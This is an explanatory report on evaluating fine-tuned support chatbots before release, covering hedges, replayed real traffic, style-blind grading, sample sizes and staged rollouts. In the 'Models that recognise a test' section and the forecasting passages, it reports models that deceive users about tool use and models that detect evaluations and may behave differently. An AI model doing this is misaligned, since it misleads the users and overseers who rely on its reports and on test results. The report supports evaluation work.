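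The model's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it hardly reflected one common source of error. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, both errors and uncertainty rose. But when they added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty stayed almost the same. The model often settled on a single lookalike almost as confidently as it had chosen the right piece. The shop's assistant might be similarly confident if it confused the return period for sale items with the general one.

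The precise description contained no hedges, but it lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged. Participants could compare the description with the instruction and spot a mismatch themselves. For the web shop, this suggests that an answer should include the rule it relies on and a link to it. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants judged recorded puzzle moves and had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong one.

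Labels outside the answer raise similar problems. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw icons for its sources, and some saw neither. These indicators slightly affected how people perceived the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Each participant judged only one example, so nobody could learn whether the chatbot's confidence was reliable.

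The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users and found they understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, and said she therefore would not need to check it herself.

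### What boilerplate caveats do

Readers may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, or take it as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, explored both possibilities in a survey of 52 people, most of them highly educated. They read short advisory texts with no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. They then rated the influence on their opinion from 1 to 5. The position and prominence of the disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratings.

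The survey is too small and exploratory to settle much. Its main measure is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 on average, almost as high as the 3.40 for the bold version. Todkar also reports that some participants trusted the AI more because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few written comments.

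Sonali Sharma's team reported in 2025 that disclaimers appeared in about 26% of answers to medical questions from 2022 language models, but only about 1% from 2025 models. Whether readers lost anything useful depends on whether the old disclaimers appeared mainly on weaker answers, which these figures don't show. With disclaimers this rare, the absence of one is no longer a sign that an answer is safe to follow.

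A boilerplate caveat can be useful even if it doesn't help identify errors. A frightened reader can act on "If you have chest pain, call an ambulance" even if it appears under every answer about the heart. Such a caveat should be judged as advice, and it can't replace a hedge on a doubtful claim.

### The case for more caution

Many researchers think current models hedge too little. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ulmer's team, which found that models put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. In the puzzle task, when the models received the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 after 16.7% and GPT-5.5 after 6.2%. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice.

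Even uninformative hedges can prevent harm if they make people check more. A customer who checks every hedged answer will find 80 of model A's 100 errors and 90 of model B's. She misses fewer errors with model B but has to check 900 answers instead of 200. If she has time for only 200 checks, she will find all 80 of model A's hedged errors but only about 20 of model B's, the same number she would find by checking answers at random.

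Extra caution also makes people reject right answers, and this problem grows as the model improves. In the puzzle experiment, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by 18.5 points, compared with the description alone. These differences were not significant, but they can illustrate the trade-off. With 36% of moves right, the hedges would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong move were at least one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If a model were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 24 times as harmful. Accepting a wrong drug dose could easily do that much harm, but misdirecting a parcel probably would not.

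## How to test a fine-tuned model for the gap before release

A team can measure most of the gap before customers use the new model. To do this, the team needs real customer messages, a way to check answers against the facts, and enough answers to tell a real change from chance. The web shop could work through these steps in order.

| Step | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the tuned model with its base and a same-data control | Which part of fine-tuning caused a change | One more training run |
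| 2. Take prompts from past conversations | Input gap | Privacy work and an answer key |
| 3. Grade facts in a neutral style and approval in the original wording | Judgment gap | Rewriting and expert time |
| 4. Run each prompt several times | Repetition gap | Several times as many answers |
| 5. Compare error rates with and without hedges | Whether warnings point to errors | Little, once the answers have grades |
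| 6. Release to a small share of users | What happens after people act on an answer | Some customers receive the errors |

### Which models to compare

The tuned model's accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, since hard questions lower any model's score. The team should also run the base model and a control model trained on the same data, using the same prompts.

Suppose the base model is right on 88% of prompts, the control on 85% and the tuned model on 84%. Training on the shop's conversations then accounts for three of the four percentage points lost, and a lower learning rate would probably help more than a less warm tone. If the control had stayed at 88%, the tone would be the more likely cause. The comparison misses any mistake that all three models share, and chance differences between training runs can distort it.

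### Prompts from past conversations

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of testing on real traffic, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team sampled user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that message, and replaced the old reply with one from the new model. The shop can do the same. To measure the input gap, it can then grade the new model's replies to these messages and to its demonstration prompts by the same rules, and compare the results.

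OpenAI used only chats from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary and business chats, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. These rules protect users but narrow the sample. OpenAI's software also could not process conversations with attached files. A shop with the same limit would have no chats in its sample from customers who sent a photo of a torn coat.

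When the shop removes personal details, it must keep the facts that decide the answer. If it deletes every date, nobody can tell whether day forty is too late. Moving all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days hides the real dates and preserves the intervals between them. The shop also has to keep test conversations out of the fine-tuning data, or the tuned model may already have learned the answers.

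Replaying conversations works less well when they are long, because the earlier replies come from the old model. The new model never has to build on its own early mistakes, which is how models in Laban's experiments went wrong. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary tests, but they were counting misbehaviour, not wrong answers.

### How well replayed conversations predict real use

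Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. For nine kinds of banned content, they could compare the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before.

Across three model changes, this gave 27 forecasts of whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Replayed conversations gave the right direction in 20 cases and challenging prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed conversations were right in 12 and challenging prompts in 7. The paper's headline figures of 92% and 54% come from those 13 cases, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much.

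The method also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked about as well. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 categories, with no significant overall advantage (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is still the more useful test because a forecast of no change can't warn of a new problem.

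The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product. A team can look for such differences by replaying the current model's own conversations with that same model. If the error rate in the replay doesn't match the one in production, the team should fix the test before using it on a new model.

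These results are about misbehaviour, so they don't show how well replayed conversations predict accuracy on ordinary questions. The shop's errors are far more common, so they are easier to count, but someone has to work out the right answer to each question.

A company without past traffic has weaker options. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44. For the shop, old emails to its human support staff would probably be a better substitute because they concern its own products and rules.

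### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Using real conversations removes many of the signs that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of records from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production records. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. The classifier relied mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions.

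Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and deployment prompts, but this doesn't show that the models used that information when answering. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam-like wording made its reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, but produced only small or inconsistent gains in accuracy. On code-repair tasks, the model followed the required layout more often but didn't produce more correct repairs. The study covers only one small model, but it suggests that exam-like prompts can improve the presentation of answers more than their correctness.

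Changing the format may not be enough for larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on the situation a prompt describes. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore checks the tasks and the software around them separately. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers summarised tasks from their own use of a coding assistant and ran them in the evaluation software. They measured whether models mentioned a test unprompted and whether they could identify one when asked.

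As an easy precaution, the shop can test the model on copies of real messages, including their typing errors and missing details. It should also use the live system prompt and tools, because a test without them differs from production whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

### Grading facts apart from style

Testing for the judgment gap requires two separate assessments of each answer. One person reads the answer in its original wording and says whether they approve of it. Another checks its facts, preferably without seeing the original wording or knowing which model wrote it.

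The shop can have a separate model restate each answer in short, plain sentences. The caring and neutral replies about the coat would both become "The customer can return the coat. The return period is 60 days." The rewriting model should not see the returns policy, because it might correct the mistake. It also has to keep conditions such as "only if unworn". Someone should compare a sample of its versions with the originals.

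The case for this step is indirect. Style influences human judges, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a grader whose accuracy differs between two versions can make the better one look worse. In its example, the grader correctly marks 90% of the old version's good answers and 95% of its bad ones. The new version is 2 points better, but the grader correctly marks only 87% of its good answers, so it appears 0.25 points worse. Grading more answers only makes the wrong result look more certain.

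The same arithmetic shows how a caring tone could hide the shop's loss of accuracy. Suppose the grader passes 90% of both models' right answers. Suppose it also passes 5% of the base model's wrong answers but, because of the tone, 30% of the tuned model's.

| Invented figures | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 88% | 84% |
| Right answers that the grader passes | 79.2% of all answers | 75.6% of all answers |
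| Wrong answers that the grader passes | 0.6% of all answers | 4.8% of all answers |
| **Measured accuracy** | **79.8%** | **80.4%** |

The tuned model now looks slightly better. People checking a separate sample from each model would see how the grader's mistakes differ between the two, which a single combined sample could hide.

Automated graders also need testing before anyone relies on them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes graders for support assistants at the bank Nubank. Three analysts labelled past conversations, and the researchers checked how often each grader matched the analysts' majority label. One grader with hand-written instructions matched it 69% of the time, although always giving the more common label would have matched it 78% of the time. After automatic tuning of their instructions, four graders reached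 73–89%.

Agreement between graders is weaker evidence. On one of the bank's tests, two models agreed almost perfectly after tuning (kappa 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but the grader the researchers compared with the analysts was right only 82% of the time. Models can apply the same instructions consistently and still share a preference for long answers.

The answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser's team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the corrected set, they found that models were more accurate and their confidence was better calibrated, since the test no longer marked confident right answers as wrong. The shop should have a second person check the key whenever several models give the same "wrong" answer.

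Like style control, neutral rewriting can remove real quality, so the shop shouldn't use the neutral grade as its only score. It can keep the approval rating as a measure of how the answer reads, without letting a higher rating offset a loss of accuracy.

### How many answers to grade

With separate random prompts for each model, the number of graded answers needed per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

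Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 88% and 84%, the bracket is 0.1056 + 0.1344 = 0.24 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so n is about 1,180.

Twenty prompts are far too few to show reliably which model is more accurate. On average, the base model would make 2.4 errors and the tuned model 3.2. Although the tuned model is less accurate, it would match or beat the base model in about 45% of such tests.

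Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number. Some questions are hard for both, and these shared errors say nothing about which model is better. Only the prompts on which the models differ matter. If b is the share that only the base model gets right and c the share that only the tuned model gets right, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose both models fail on 9% of prompts, only the tuned model fails on 7%, and only the base model fails on 3%. The tuned model's accuracy is still 84% and the base model's is still 88%, but the shop now needs about 480 prompts. If the models' errors are unrelated, exactly one model fails on about 24% of prompts (b + c), and the shop again needs 1,180.

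At five minutes per answer, grading 480 answers from each of the two models takes 80 hours, and the same-data control adds 40. The shop would then know the difference to within about 2.8 points (a 95% confidence interval). It should decide beforehand how large a loss would stop the release. A statistically non-significant result doesn't show that the models are equally accurate, since a small test can easily miss a loss.

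A targeted test needs far fewer answers. In the shop's invented example, accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on prompts that expressed a mistaken belief or distress. About 80 separate such prompts per model would be enough to detect the drop. But the team has to suspect the problem first, and it can't estimate overall accuracy from these prompts unless it weights them by their share of real traffic.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that deployment decisions can also change with the tasks, their mix of difficulty, and the judge. The sample-size formula accounts only for chance in sampling prompts and answers, so 1,180 answers from an unrepresentative week would still give a misleading result.

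### Repeated runs and hedges

To measure the repetition gap, the shop could run each prompt five times at the live settings and count how often all five answers are right (pass^5). Rabanser and colleagues also used five runs, and their results varied even though they set the temperature to zero where they could, so one run isn't enough even at that setting.

One way to score a model's consistency is to calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and then average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. This measure should accompany accuracy, not replace it.

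The same study ran each task with five rewordings and made tools fail at random with 20% probability. Most of the 15 models handled the tool failures well but varied much more in how they handled rewordings. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, though the study measured this on two benchmarks, not in live products.

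Repeated runs on one prompt give less information about average accuracy than the same number of runs on different prompts. If the results of two runs on the same prompt have correlation ρ, k runs give as much information as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] separate prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, five runs are equivalent to only 1.7 prompts. A team that can grade a fixed number of answers should therefore use many prompts to measure accuracy and repeat only a subset.

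The hedge comparison can use the same graded answers. The shop should mark hedges in the original wording, before rewriting removes them, and should not count boilerplate caveats. Among 480 answers, a tuned model that is right 84% of the time makes about 77 errors, enough to reveal a large difference in error rate between hedged and unhedged answers. The comparison shows whether hedges help predict errors, but not whether customers act on them.

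### Release to a small share of users

A staged release limits the harm from anything the tests missed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version, watching it for 24–48 hours, and returning to the previous version if results get worse. Nubank began each version of its card-delivery assistant at 1%.

Two days is long enough to find a version that crashes or answers in the wrong language, but too short to find the shop's most important error, which comes to light after a customer has posted a parcel. The sample is also small. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a week and the new version handles 5% of them, it will handle about 29 in two days and take nearly 12 weeks to reach 1,180.

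The shop should therefore follow each conversation until it knows how it turned out. It could count refunds refused after the assistant promised them, and customers who had to write again within a week. It should randomly assign customers to the old or new version and compare these outcomes between the two groups. If it relied on ratings alone, it would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with its GPT-4o update.

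Nubank has the closest evidence from customer support that offline tests can predict results in use. Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of the card-delivery assistant and found that those with fewer failures in offline grading generally had higher customer satisfaction and solved more cases without human staff. The best versions cut the offline failure rate by 20–25 points, and satisfaction rose by 37 points. Satisfaction barely rose for one version that had barely improved offline.

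These figures are encouraging, but the bank had already used the offline scores to exclude weak versions, so nobody saw how those versions would have performed with customers. The changes were mainly to instructions, tools and the underlying model, not to fine-tuning. The live measures also leave out correctness. If a customer is given a false deadline and leaves happy, the customer counts as satisfied and the case as solved without staff. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can also raise satisfaction by passing difficult cases to staff.

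Schultzberg gives a case where the prediction failed. He had a model rate how clear headlines from the website Upworthy were about what readers would get, then compared the ratings with clicks in 183 experiments. Differences in clarity explained about 2% of the variation in how much the headlines changed clicks, even after a correction for measurement noise. This is unsurprising, since a clear headline may leave readers with less reason to click. The shop should therefore choose an offline measure close to the outcome it cares about.

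Even a good offline measure can rarely replace live testing. For a hypothetical support assistant where shifts in the offline measure explain 60% of the variation in live results, Schultzberg calculates that a company could release 14% of changes and reject 6% on offline evidence alone, with at most a 10% risk of error in each decision. The other 80% would still need a live test. His method also requires a record of many comparable launches, which a small company won't have.

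If the shop starts skipping live tests after good offline results, it will stop learning whether those results still predict anything. Schultzberg recommends live-testing a random share of the changes that do well offline. Methods for monitoring the model after release need similar checks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found few methods that anyone had evaluated in a live product, and counted 45 cases where the only support was a claim that the method worked.

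### New uses and rare, severe errors

Past conversations can't contain questions about a product the shop hasn't sold yet. A better assistant may also attract new uses, such as customers asking it to compare repair costs or draft a complaint to the courier. The shop can write test prompts for the changes it expects and check early conversations after launch for changes it didn't expect.

Rare errors are harder to find. If the assistant gives dangerous advice about a battery once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,180 answers has only an 11% chance of containing a case. If the sample contains none, the true rate could still be about one in 400. Even OpenAI's far larger simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

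The team has to look for such errors deliberately, by testing prompts about batteries, allergies or children's products and by having people try to provoke harmful answers. It should report severe failures separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do with safety, because one dangerous reply hardly changes an average. It can also have the assistant pass questions on these topics to a person, which limits the damage from errors the tests didn't find.
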